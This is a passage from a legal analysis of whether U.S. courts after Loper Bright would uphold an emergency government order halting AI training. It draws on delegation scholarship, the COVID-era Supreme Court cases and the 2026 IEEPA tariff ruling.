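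Stephenson's main example is a federal law that generally bans projects that would harass protected marine mammals, but lets the Interior Department permit those that would harass only "small numbers" of them. Less than 1 percent of the right whales is clearly a small number and more than half clearly is not, but a judge can't tell from the statute whether 5, 15 or 30 percent is small. Stephenson argues in *Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright*, his summary of the article for Notice & Comment, that a judge who picked a figure would be making policy, and that Congress more plausibly meant the agency to do it. He also points out that *Gray* and *Hearst* were leading cases when Congress passed the APA in 1946, and that almost all the experts who wrote about section 706 at the time thought it kept the existing standard of review.

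Stephenson would not extend the presumption to the many hard questions that offer a choice between a few distinct answers, such as whether Congress used a word in its ordinary or its technical sense, or whether an agency may consider cost. He would leave those to judges, who should listen to the agency but need not defer. Under *Chevron*, by contrast, the agency would have won on both kinds of question if its answer was reasonable.

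The strict side's best argument is that Congress can give an official the final say in two or three words, and often does. When it leaves those words out, as it did in the hardship provision, a court that defers anyway gives the agency authority that Congress withheld. Ryan Mulvey, who has been lead counsel for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, adds in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* (2026) that Roberts rejected the whole theory that unclear language delegates authority. He also doubts that a few inconsistent cases from the 1940s amount to a doctrine.

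Mulvey partly disagrees with Thapar. He thinks "appropriate" and "reasonable" are themselves express delegations, because such words are best read to mean that the agency may choose among reasonable options. This seems closer to what Roberts wrote, since he did not say that such words must appear with "judgment" or "finds". Thapar inferred that requirement from the statutes Roberts cited in a footnote. If Mulvey is right, the strict test excludes bare adjectives such as "unusual" but not "appropriate" on its own. The status of "necessary" is less clear, because Roberts did not list it as an example, though it appears beside "appropriate" in one of the statutes he cited.

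Other scholars have leaned toward a broader reading of the exception. Vermeule, in *Implied Delegations After Loper*, tentatively concludes that a delegation need not be express. Sohoni (2025), in *Chevron's Legacy*, writes that a statute may qualify even if it does not spell out the delegation clearly.

The two tests would sort the decided cases differently. Under Stephenson's test, "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" is a question of degree, so the Board would probably have received deference. In the herring dispute, the residual clause has a good chance of passing Thapar's test, because "as are determined to be" assigns the judgment to someone. But whether the Service may make owners pay is a yes-or-no question, and Stephenson would probably leave a question like that to the judge.

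Stephenson's test would give an AI halt limited support. He would withhold deference if the line to be drawn is so significant that Congress must have had a specific intent about it, and a 90-day stop to an industry's largest projects may well qualify. The narrow order has a better claim to deference, since whether one training run is dangerous enough is a question of degree. But his presumption applies only to decisions an agency reaches through a relatively formal process, such as public notice and comment or a formal hearing. An agency that issued its order in a few days would struggle to meet that condition.

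An ongoing dispute over toxic chemicals may show how courts treat a vague description of danger. A federal cleanup law lets EPA designate substances as hazardous if they "may present substantial danger". In D.C. Circuit briefs that Stephenson cites, business groups say the court must interpret those words itself, and EPA says Congress left the agency to decide which substances qualify.

### What the Supreme Court has said since

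*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to applying the passage. The case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to prepare a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects before approving it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a court should ask only whether the statement was reasonable and reasonably explained, and should give the agency substantial deference. Stephenson reads the opinion as treating "significant" and "feasible" as words that delegate discretion. If that reading is right, the opinion is hard to reconcile with Thapar's rule, because the words delegate without an accompanying phrase such as "in the agency's judgment".

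Mulvey disagrees. He thinks the court still decides what "detailed" means, and that Kavanaugh deferred only on which details a particular statement should include, which is a matter of fact and expert prediction. Stephenson thinks this confuses applying a legal term with finding a fact. On either reading, the case is weak support for a halt because the Act is purely procedural. The discretion in *Seven County* concerned how much an agency must study and write, and gave it no power over private conduct.

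The Court then had a chance in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* to decide how *Loper Bright* applies when an agency fits undisputed facts to a legal standard. The immigration board had accepted an asylum seeker's account of threats and assaults in his home country but concluded that they did not amount to "persecution". According to Mulvey, the Court avoided the general question by holding that immigration law itself requires deferential review of removal orders. Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports that at the argument in another case, about the Sentencing Commission's commentary, Justice Gorsuch asked whether a delegation inferred from a statute's silence could survive *Loper Bright*. His question suggests some sympathy for the strict side, but it doesn't commit him to that position.

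### How often agencies win

Two surveys have counted the results in the lower courts. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) covers the first six months, to late December 2024, and includes all 111 federal appeals decisions that cited the case and the 121 trial court decisions that engaged with it seriously. Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. Craig cautions that many of the rules would have been vulnerable without *Loper Bright*. The split is mildly encouraging for the narrow order, which resembles an ordinary agency order more than a rule, but probably few of the orders in her sample were as unusual as one that stops a company's research.

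Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, covered the first 14 months for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. They sorted 91 cases by the point that decided each one:

| What decided the case | Cases | Agency won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron still controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
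| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

For comparison, a 2017 study put the agencies' success rate under Chevron at 77 percent.

The third row shows why government lawyers invoke the delegation passage, but it overstates how much the passage helps them, because it counts only the 18 agencies that had already persuaded a judge that Congress had given them discretion. That is usually the harder part, and agencies that tried and failed appear in other rows. A "win" means only that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, and a few winning agencies lost their rules for other reasons. With only 18 cases, two or three different results would change the percentage noticeably.

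The table is less encouraging for an agency that hopes to win on respect for its expertise. In the last group of 49, courts weighed the *Skidmore* factors in 15 cases, and agencies won eight of them, about the same share as in the group as a whole. In *Mayfield*, Elrod had questioned what *Skidmore* can still add, since a court must accept the agency's reading if it is the best one and reject it if it is not.

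An agency with discretion can still lose in court if it exceeds that discretion. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes a case in which an agency had discretion to set rates but exceeded it in how it set them. A Sixth Circuit case is closer to the narrow order, because it involved a National Labor Relations Board order for one company to bargain with a union. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* reports that the court found substantial evidence for the Board's factual findings but threw out the order because the standard behind it was an improper use of the Board's authority to decide cases. A developer could likewise defeat a halt without disputing any of the government's evidence about its model.

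### Three ways to write "necessary"

The fisheries statute happens to contain several versions of the same phrase. A plan must contain measures that "are necessary and appropriate". It may contain others that "are determined to be necessary and appropriate". A regional council may propose regulations that it "deems necessary or appropriate". Under *Chevron* these differences would rarely have mattered. Under Thapar's test they could decide a case, and the phrases in emergency statutes can be sorted in the same way:

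| Wording | Who judges necessity under Thapar's test |
|---|---|
| The President may take "necessary" measures | The court, without deference |
| He may take such measures "as he deems necessary" | Very probably the President |
| He may take measures "in his judgment necessary" | The President |

The last version is the safest for the government because "judgment" is one of the words Thapar named and appears in a statute Roberts cited. Thapar did not list "deems," but his list was only a set of examples, and the word serves the same function. "Determined to be necessary" is slightly weaker because a reader has to work out from the rest of the statute who makes the determination.

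If the statute said only "necessary", a developer could ask the judge to decide afresh whether halting its run was necessary, and could offer evidence that closer monitoring would have been enough. Under either of the other two versions, the judge would ask whether the official had stayed within the power granted and, if the official worked for an agency, whether the decision was reasoned. Thapar's strict test also does not require formal procedure, so "in his judgment" under that test protects an order written in a few days better than a vague term does under Stephenson's.

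All three phrases concern only whether a measure is necessary. Courts decide for themselves what kind of measure the statute allows and what it may be used on. An official who may close ports "as he deems necessary" has wide discretion over when to close one, but no court would defer to his view that the word "ports" covers data centers.

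## The pandemic orders on evictions, vaccines and student loans

Between 2021 and 2023, the Supreme Court ruled on four measures that federal agencies had taken during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each measure relied on a statute that lets a particular official judge what is "necessary", so all four statutes would probably pass Thapar's strict test. Chevron was still the law at the time, but the government lost three of the four cases.

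| Measure | Words that gave the discretion | Scale | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on evictions (2021) | regulations "as in his judgment are necessary" to stop disease spreading | 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction | 6–3 against |
| Vaccine-or-test rule for large employers (2022) | the Secretary "determines" that workers face "grave danger" and that an emergency standard is "necessary" | 84 million workers | 6–3 against |
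| Vaccine rule for health workers (2022) | requirements the Secretary "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients | about 10 million workers | 5–4 in favor |
| Student-loan cancellation (2023) | power to "waive or modify" loan rules "as the Secretary deems necessary" in an emergency | about 43 million borrowers and $430 billion | 6–3 against |

The eviction ban rested on "in his judgment", the safest wording a government lawyer could hope for, and it still fell.

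### The eviction ban

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with certain kinds of federal support, and it let the ban expire in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed its own ban on every rented home in the country. Landlords who broke it faced fines of up to $250,000 and up to a year in jail. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the CDC extended it three more times, to the end of July 2021.

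The CDC relied on a 1944 statute for its eviction moratorium. Its first sentence lets an official make the regulations he judges necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The second gives examples of what he may do to enforce them, including inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary".

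The government argued that the statute's first sentence covered whatever the CDC thought necessary. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court majority answered in an unsigned opinion that the examples in the second sentence show what kind of measure Congress had in mind. Each example attacks the disease directly, by finding, isolating or destroying it. A ban on evictions works much less directly, by keeping tenants in place when some might otherwise move to another state while infected. The majority held that the ban was the wrong kind of measure, without disputing the CDC's view that it would reduce infections.

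The majority added the major questions doctrine as a second reason. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, and the justices took the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental aid as a rough measure of its economic effect. The ban also regulated the relationship between landlord and tenant, which state law normally governs. The government could name no limit on the CDC's power except that the agency had to consider a measure necessary. The justices asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries to the sick, or make manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home. A lawyer defending an AI halt should expect similar questions, and would need a statute that clearly limits the agency's power.

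Justice Breyer's dissent makes a good case on the text. Nobody disputed that the statute allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. One of the statute's main drafters had told Congress that the second sentence was meant to expressly authorize inspections and other enforcement steps, and Breyer inferred that it was not meant to narrow the first. Health officials had also stopped landlords from removing influenza patients in 1920, so there was precedent for the idea when Congress legislated in 1944. Judge Smith's later reading of the catch-all clause in the fisheries statute is closer to Breyer's approach than to the majority's. But the majority's approach binds lower courts, and under it a phrase like "other measures" grants less power than it appears to when it follows a list. If the list in an emergency statute contains only inspections and reports,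 a court could well hold that an order to stop work is a different kind of measure.

The ban lasted surprisingly long given how plainly unlawful the majority found it. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to end it in June 2021, and four justices would have done so. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he voted to leave the ban in place because it was due to end in a few weeks and the time would help officials distribute rental aid. It expired on July 31. Three days later the CDC imposed it again in counties with high transmission, which by late August included more than 90 percent of all counties. The Court ended it on August 26.

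The narrow order could benefit from the same patience, since 30 days may pass before the Supreme Court acts. But the government should not rely on this, because a lower court can move much faster. Later that year, the Fifth Circuit blocked the workplace vaccine rule a week after publication. The CDC's experience also suggests that a halt would lose this advantage once renewed.

### The vaccine-or-test rule for large employers

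The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, sets workplace safety standards. It normally has to publish a proposed standard, take public comments and offer an opportunity for a hearing first. A clause from 1970 lets it skip those steps and issue a temporary standard at once if the Secretary of Labor determines that workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents, or "from new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them.

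In November 2021 OSHA used this clause to require employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that each worker either was vaccinated or wore a mask and took a weekly test. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalizations in six months.

The statute's wording seemed to fit the pandemic. The government's *Response in Opposition to the Applications for a Stay* (Prelogar, 2021) argued that a virus unknown in the United States before 2020 was obviously a new hazard. It also argued that the danger was grave because, by OSHA's figures, 1 in 202 working-age Americans who caught the disease died of it. The statute also makes the Secretary's determinations conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, so OSHA's factual findings were hard to challenge.

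In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Supreme Court majority blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule because the statute covers *occupational* dangers. The majority reasoned that people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events, and that a risk everyone faces all day does not become a workplace hazard just because they also face it at work. OSHA had used the emergency clause only nine times before the pandemic, and never for anything so broad. Courts had fully upheld only one of the six earlier rules that were challenged. In a footnote, the majority declined to say whether the rule met the clause's other requirements. Because it had already decided that this kind of danger was outside the Secretary's authority, it never reviewed the judgment that Congress had left to him.

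The majority also refused to weigh the lives the rule would save against the billions of dollars employers said it would cost them, because it said that choice belonged to elected officials. An agency that halted AI training could lose in the same way, even with excellent evidence of danger.

The OSHA case is, however, the most useful of the three losing cases for the narrow order. The majority accepted that OSHA could regulate COVID-19 where a job carries a special risk, and called such targeted rules "plainly permissible". Its examples were researchers who handle the virus and people who work in especially crowded spaces. The same statute could therefore support a narrow measure even though a broad one had failed. A developer who received the narrow order would argue, as in *West Virginia*, that the government was really claiming power over every training run. The government could reply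 that the Court easily distinguished a narrow power from a broad one in the OSHA case.

The broad order looks more like OSHA's vaccine rule, which the Supreme Court blocked. OSHA had set its threshold at 100 employees because it was confident that larger firms had the administrative systems to comply quickly, and it was still studying smaller ones. That reason was sensible but had little to do with who was most at risk. The majority objected that lifeguards faced the same rule as medics, and that OSHA had selected 84 million people "simply because they work for employers with more than 100 employees". An agency that set a threshold of 10^26 operations because runs of that size are easy to identify would invite the same objection.

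Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, used two of OSHA's statements against it. The agency had claimed that the emergency clause gave it "almost unlimited discretion". If that was true, he wrote, the clause was probably unconstitutional. He also noted that less than two years earlier, OSHA had told a federal court that the statute did not authorize "sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside the workplace. Developers' lawyers would search for past statements in which officials said that existing law gives them no power over AI training.

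### The vaccine rule for health workers

The government won the other vaccine case, *Biden v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided the same day, January 13, 2022. The Court allowed the Department of Health and Human Services to require vaccination at hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for people who are elderly, disabled or poor. Thomas wrote in his dissent that the rule covered 10 million workers, while the medical news outlet AJMC reported more than 17 million at about 76,000 facilities. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both vaccine cases.

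Two agencies had responded to the same virus with similar measures, under statutes that both use the word "necessary". The majority saw three differences, all about how well each rule fitted its agency's job.

The first was the danger to patients. The statute concerns their health and safety, and a nurse with COVID-19 endangers them in particular. In many facilities, at least 35 percent of the staff were unvaccinated.

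The second was the Department's past practice. The Department had long required facilities to run infection control programs, and it set detailed conditions on subjects as varied as organ transplants and the training of dietitians. At the hearing, Missouri's lawyer accepted that the Secretary could use the same statutory powers to impose all kinds of infection control measures, which made it hard to argue that the statute covered only paperwork.

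The third was that vaccine requirements were already familiar in health care. States commonly required health workers to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles, but such requirements were new to most other workplaces.

The majority admitted that the rule went further than anything the Department had done before to control infection, but accepted this because the Department had never faced an infection problem on such a scale. A court may therefore uphold a new use of an old statute. The Department was extending its usual work, whereas the CDC had gone beyond its usual work of disease control to regulate leases.

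The form of the rule probably also contributed to the result, because it set a condition on federal money and did not command anyone directly. But the majority did not rely on this, and in the student-loan case the next year Roberts refused to exempt government benefits from the major questions doctrine.

Thomas, joined in dissent by Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett, pointed out that the relevant statute contained no "health and safety" language for 5 of the 15 kinds of facility. The majority replied that those facilities employed less than 3 percent of the workers. Howe (2022), in the SCOTUSblog article *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces but green-lights vaccine mandate*, quotes his broader argument that if Congress had wanted a vaccine mandate, "it would have done what it has done elsewhere" and authorized one specifically. One more vote for that argument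 would have defeated the government in its best case, where the agency was doing its ordinary work.

Once the majority had decided that the statute covered the rule, it reviewed the Department's choices much more leniently. It asked only whether the Department had stayed "within a zone of reasonableness", and found that it had. The Department had considered the alternative of required testing, the immunity of people who had already been ill, and the risk that staff would quit. The majority also let it issue the rule without taking comments first, on the ground that waiting would have led to more deaths that winter, and accepted the claim of urgency even though the Department had spent two months writing the 73-page rule.

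Roberts described the same sequence two years later in *Loper Bright*'s delegation passage. *Missouri* is therefore a good model for defending an AI halt, but hard to copy, because no agency has decades of practice regulating training runs. The government would do best to act through an agency that already deals with the particular danger, and to choose a measure that the agency has used on something similar.

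### Student loans

The Court decided *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) after full briefing and argument, in a signed opinion by Roberts. It decided the other three cases quickly, on emergency applications.

The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of the federal student-loan programs as he deems necessary in connection with a war or national emergency. The Act is meant partly to keep the emergency from leaving borrowers worse off on their loans. In 2022 the Secretary used it to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for borrowers who earned less than $125,000 a year, or up to $20,000 if they had received a Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families. About half of the 43 million eligible borrowers would have owed nothing more.

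Roberts held that to "modify" a rule is to make a modest change to it. Congress had allowed cancellation in a few specific situations, such as a borrower's death or permanent disability, and the Secretary had in effect replaced those provisions with a new program for nearly every borrower. The power to "waive" did not authorize the plan either, because the Secretary had written new terms in place of existing requirements. Earlier secretaries had mostly used the Act for small procedural changes.

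On this reading, "deems necessary" lets the Secretary decide when a waiver or modification is needed, but not what counts as one. The same limit would apply to an emergency statute that lets the President "inspect" or "allocate" something as he deems necessary. The first question would be whether stopping a training run is a form of inspecting or allocating.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, and found no clear authorization for a plan of this size. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had used broad words on purpose, because nobody can foresee what an emergency will require, and that the majority had substituted its own view of how much power the Secretary should have. Her argument is strongest for emergency statutes, where broad wording is least likely to be an accident. A majority of the Court has not accepted it, and according to a statement in the 2026 tariff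 ruling, emergency statutes are not exempt from the major questions doctrine.

Justice Barrett agreed with Roberts but wrote separately to explain her view of the doctrine. She imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park, she has followed the words of the instruction but gone beyond what any reasonable person would take it to mean. Barrett sees the doctrine as a reminder to read statutes with the same common sense, and she does not think it requires courts to reject the best reading in favor of a narrower one.

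This matters more after *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find the best reading of a statute in every case. If Barrett is right, they should use common sense about what Congress would delegate to find that reading. A developer could then make the babysitter argument against the narrow order too, without proving that one company's 30-day delay is a question of vast significance. The government would also benefit, because it could win with the best reading even if that reading was not perfectly clear.

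### Whether deference would have saved the losing orders

Chevron was still in force when the Court decided these four cases, but the majorities did not mention it, either in the three the government lost or in the one it won. This suggests that the end of Chevron is not the main obstacle to an emergency halt.

A lack of deference does not seem to explain the government's losses either. Prelogar argued that the statute "unambiguously" authorized the workplace rule, and the Sixth Circuit had agreed with her on that ground before the Supreme Court intervened. Chevron deference applied only when a statute was ambiguous, so it would not have affected the decision of a judge who found this one clear either way.

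An ambiguous statute would not have helped the agencies much either. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court said that "even if the text were ambiguous", the scope of the CDC's claim would count against it. In *West Virginia*, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, Roberts wrote that the justices were "reluctant to read into ambiguous statutory text" a power of that kind. Ambiguity helped an agency under Chevron but hurts it under the major questions doctrine, so a court can't decide the same case by both rules. For the largest orders, the Court had chosen the major questions doctrine well before it overruled Chevron in 2024.

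The Supreme Court had openly set Chevron aside in *King v. Burwell* (2015). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives tax credits to people who buy health insurance on "an Exchange established by the State". An exchange is an online market for insurance, and the federal government ran it in 34 states that had not set one up. An Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rule allowed the credits in every state. An appeals court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the rule under Chevron.

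Roberts, writing for six justices, refused to defer to the IRS. The credits cost billions of dollars a year and affected the price of insurance for millions of people. He wrote that Congress would have said so expressly if it had wanted to leave such a question to an agency, and that it was especially unlikely to have chosen the IRS, which has no expertise in health insurance policy. He then interpreted the statute himself and upheld the credits. He reasoned that insurance markets in the 34 states would probably have collapsed without them, and that Congress had passed the Act to improve those markets.

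*King* comes close to isolating the effect of losing deference, because the Court withheld deference without requiring clear authorization. The government won, but it might well have lost under the later version of the major questions doctrine, since Roberts conceded that the challengers had strong arguments about the statute's plain meaning. For an order as large as the broad one, the evidence therefore suggests that the end of Chevron matters less than the major questions doctrine.

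### The smaller orders that Chevron protected

The argument for the opposite view is that Supreme Court cases are poor evidence of how much Chevron mattered. The Court hears only a few dozen cases a year and tends to choose important ones. The pandemic cases were also disputes about the outer limits of a statute, where judges are least inclined to defer to an agency. If Chevron mattered, it did so in ordinary, little-noticed cases in the appeals courts, where an agency with a plausible reading of the statute usually won.

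The figures support this. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's 2017 study found that agencies won 77 percent of the time in appeals courts under Chevron, but only about 39 percent of the time when the courts gave them no deference. Some of that gap must come from the judges' choice of method, because a judge who already agreed with an agency could easily uphold its position by applying Chevron. But the gap seems too large for that to be the only explanation. The herring rule, which the D.C. Circuit upheld by deferring to the agency, is a later example of the kind of small measure that Chevron protected.

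Chevron also applied to more disputes about agency power than the pandemic cases suggest. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), a statute required local governments to decide on applications for cell-phone towers "within a reasonable period of time". The FCC set the period at 90 days for equipment added to an existing tower and 150 days for other applications. Two Texas cities argued that the Commission had no authority to interpret that provision. The Supreme Court held that Chevron applied even to a dispute about the scope of an agency's authority. "Reasonable" is one of the words in Roberts's delegation passage, so the Commission might still be allowed to choose 90 days over 60, but after Loper Bright a court would decide without deference whether the statute gave the Commission that choice.

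The contrary view is therefore right about small orders, and the narrow order may be one of them. But Chevron would probably not have covered a halt written in a few days anyway. Losing Chevron deference would matter more if an agency followed a 30-day halt with a permanent rule, took public comments on it, and asked a court to accept a debatable reading of an old statute. The agency would now have to persuade the court that its reading was the best one, as the IRS did in *King*, and Congress might have written the statute before anyone had trained a model.

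## The 2026 tariff ruling and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Agencies issued all four of the pandemic measures, but the President himself signed the emergency orders at issue in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in that case, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. His lawyers would probably consider the same Act early if he wanted to halt AI training. The Court's reasoning weakens the case for an order that forbids an activity less than the case for one that taxes it. But the Act covers only foreign threats and property with a foreign interest, and a halt would have to fit within those limits.

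### The Act and the tariffs

Congress passed the Act in 1977. Until then, Presidents had relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which by 1941 gave them much the same powers in war and in other national emergencies. Congress limited the 1917 law to wartime and put the peacetime powers in the new Act.

To use the 1977 Act, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The Act then authorizes him to act in nine ways, including to "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit". These powers apply to dealings in property, such as its use, transfer, importation and exportation, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property.

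Presidents use the Act often. According to figures Justice Gorsuch cited, since 1990 they have each year issued about 4.5 executive orders under it and declared 1.5 new emergencies. One order blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The first emergency, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

In 2025 President Trump declared two emergencies, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and one over trade deficits. He put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 percent on most Chinese goods, and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Two small businesses sued in one court, and five others and 12 states sued in another.

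The challengers won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their own rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case, about a year after the first orders. If courts paused their rulings against an AI halt in the same way, even the 90-day broad order could expire before the Supreme Court ruled on it. The government can refund a tariff, even if the process is the "mess" Justice Kavanaugh expected, but it could not give a developer back the months lost to a halt.

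### What six justices held

SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) described the decision as splintered, and the votes on each point need separating:

| Position | Justices |
|---|---|
| The power to "regulate ... importation" does not include tariffs | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
| The major questions doctrine also rules out the tariffs, even under an emergency statute | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
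| An ordinary reading is enough, so the doctrine is unnecessary | Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson |
| The Act authorizes the tariffs | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh |

Only the first row of the table is the holding. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which stand 16 words apart in the Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Act's nine verbs include no reference to tariffs or duties, although Congress consistently uses such words when it lets a President impose them. Many other statutes let an agency "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that power includes taxation. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. The Act also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made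 part of the Act unconstitutional.

In dissent, Kavanaugh made the government's best argument, which was that it seemed odd for the Act to let a President block all imports from China, as everyone accepted, but not take the milder step of charging $1 on them. Roberts answered that tariffs differ from the Act's other powers in kind, not degree, because they raise revenue from American importers. That answer would not much help an AI developer challenging a halt, because a halt raises no revenue and the government could present it as a mild form of something the Act already allows.

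Justice Kagan reached the same result by what she called "straight-up statutory construction". She paired the Act's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of dealing in property that it lists, which gives 99 powers. Apart from the claimed tariff power, the other 98 all restrict or control foreign commerce in some way without raising revenue, so a power to impose tariffs would be "the odd man out". It would also let any President escape the caps, time limits and hearings in the ordinary tariff laws by identifying a foreign threat. One of the 99 is a power to "prohibit" the "use" of property, which fairly describes what a halt to AI training would do.

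The majority also said it was not trying to define the full extent of the President's power over imports, so it left nearly everything else in the Act as it was.

The case helps show how courts review an order that the President signs himself. Section 706 does not apply to such an order, but Roberts still interpreted the Act without deferring to the President's reading, and he did not mention *Loper Bright*. Kavanaugh noted that the executive branch accepted that courts have the final word on what the Act authorizes. A President who signed a halt himself should therefore not expect a more favorable reading of the statute than an agency would get.

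### What three justices said about emergencies

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined another part of Roberts's opinion, making it a plurality, which supports the result but lacks a majority. He argued there that even if "regulate" could include tariffs, a power of this size needs clear authorization. The government had pointed to projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, far more than the amount at stake in the student loan case.

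The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress writes them to give the President flexibility. Roberts refused because an emergency can be a pretext for taking power from Congress, and emergencies under this Act tend to last. The government claimed that courts cannot review the declaration of an emergency, and Congress can end one directly only by passing a new law, which the President can veto. Roberts therefore expected Congress to speak clearly before handing over a power without limits. He did not accept that a statute grants every major power its text could plausibly support just because it deals with major problems.

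This passage does not bind lower courts because it is from a plurality, but it carries more weight than three votes normally would because Roberts was repeating an answer that a majority had already given in *Biden v. Nebraska*. A lower court that wanted to create an emergency exception would first have to distinguish that decision. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not defend an exception either. They have opposed the doctrine itself in earlier cases and saw no need to use it here.

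The justices who joined the plurality disagreed about where the doctrine comes from. Gorsuch traced it to an old rule in the law of agents and corporations, under which anyone who claims an extraordinary delegated power must point to clear words granting it. Barrett stood by her view from the student-loan case that the doctrine is only a way of reading statutes in context.

### Foreign affairs

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, accepted the doctrine and agreed that the tariffs were a major question. He thought the authorization was clear enough, partly because President Nixon had put a 10 percent tariff on almost all imports in 1971, and a specialized appeals court had upheld that tariff under the same words in the 1917 law. Roberts answered that one expressly limited opinion from a specialized court could not settle what the words meant.

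Kavanaugh's other argument matters more for AI. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, including foreign trade, and should not start. In his view, Congress often deliberately gives the President broad discretion in that area, so courts should read the statute as written, without putting "a thumb on the scale" against the President.

Roberts rejected this for tariffs only. The President has no constitutional power of his own to impose them in peacetime, and Roberts would not expect Congress to give up its power over them in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch would consider relaxing the doctrine where the President has some constitutional authority of his own, such as his command of the armed forces, but not merely because an order has a foreign purpose. He pointed out that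 the Court had applied the doctrine to measures against COVID-19, which was also a global threat.

A government lawyer would certainly describe an AI halt as a matter of national security, and might hope to win two more votes in addition to the three dissenters in the tariff case. But a ban on computing by an American company in the United States is harder to classify as foreign affairs than a tax on imports. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though he justified it by the Korean War.

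The three dissenters would not necessarily vote to uphold a halt either. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign trade, because importing is a privilege. He would not let Congress delegate the power to set rules under which people lose life, liberty or property, however clearly it tried. His examples of such rules include those for interstate trade that carry fines or imprisonment. An order that stopped a developer from using its own computers, backed by criminal penalties, looks like one of those rules. Thomas could therefore vote against a halt under the same Act, even though he voted to uphold the tariffs.

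### Two sweeping orders that survived

The majority had to explain a unanimous precedent that seemed to favor the President. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld charges on imported oil under section 232(b) of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. If an investigation finds that imports of a product threaten national security, that section lets the President take such action "as he deems necessary" to "adjust the imports" of that product.

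In 1975 President Ford used this power to impose license fees on imported oil. Utility companies and several states sued. They accepted that he could limit the quantity of oil imports, even to zero, but argued that "adjust" did not let him charge fees on them. The D.C. Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court reversed because it found nothing in the wording that confined him to quotas. It reasoned that quotas would not always be a workable response to a national security threat, and that without fees the President could not deal with some of the problems Congress had in mind.

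Kavanaugh thought the tariffs should follow easily from *Algonquin*, because "adjust the imports" is no more explicit about money than "regulate ... importation". The majority disagreed for two reasons. A neighboring subsection of the 1962 law mentions duties, and section 232(b) of that law lets the President do what he "deems necessary", while the 1977 Act contains no "such sweeping, discretion-conferring language".

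Kavanaugh objected that the 1976 Court had relied on "adjust the imports", not on the words about discretion. That is mostly right, since the dispute was about what "adjust" covers. But the Court in *Algonquin* also quoted the discretionary words and read them as giving the President some choice over the *method* of adjusting imports. It ended its opinion by warning that the President could not take any action he liked merely because it had some remote effect on imports.

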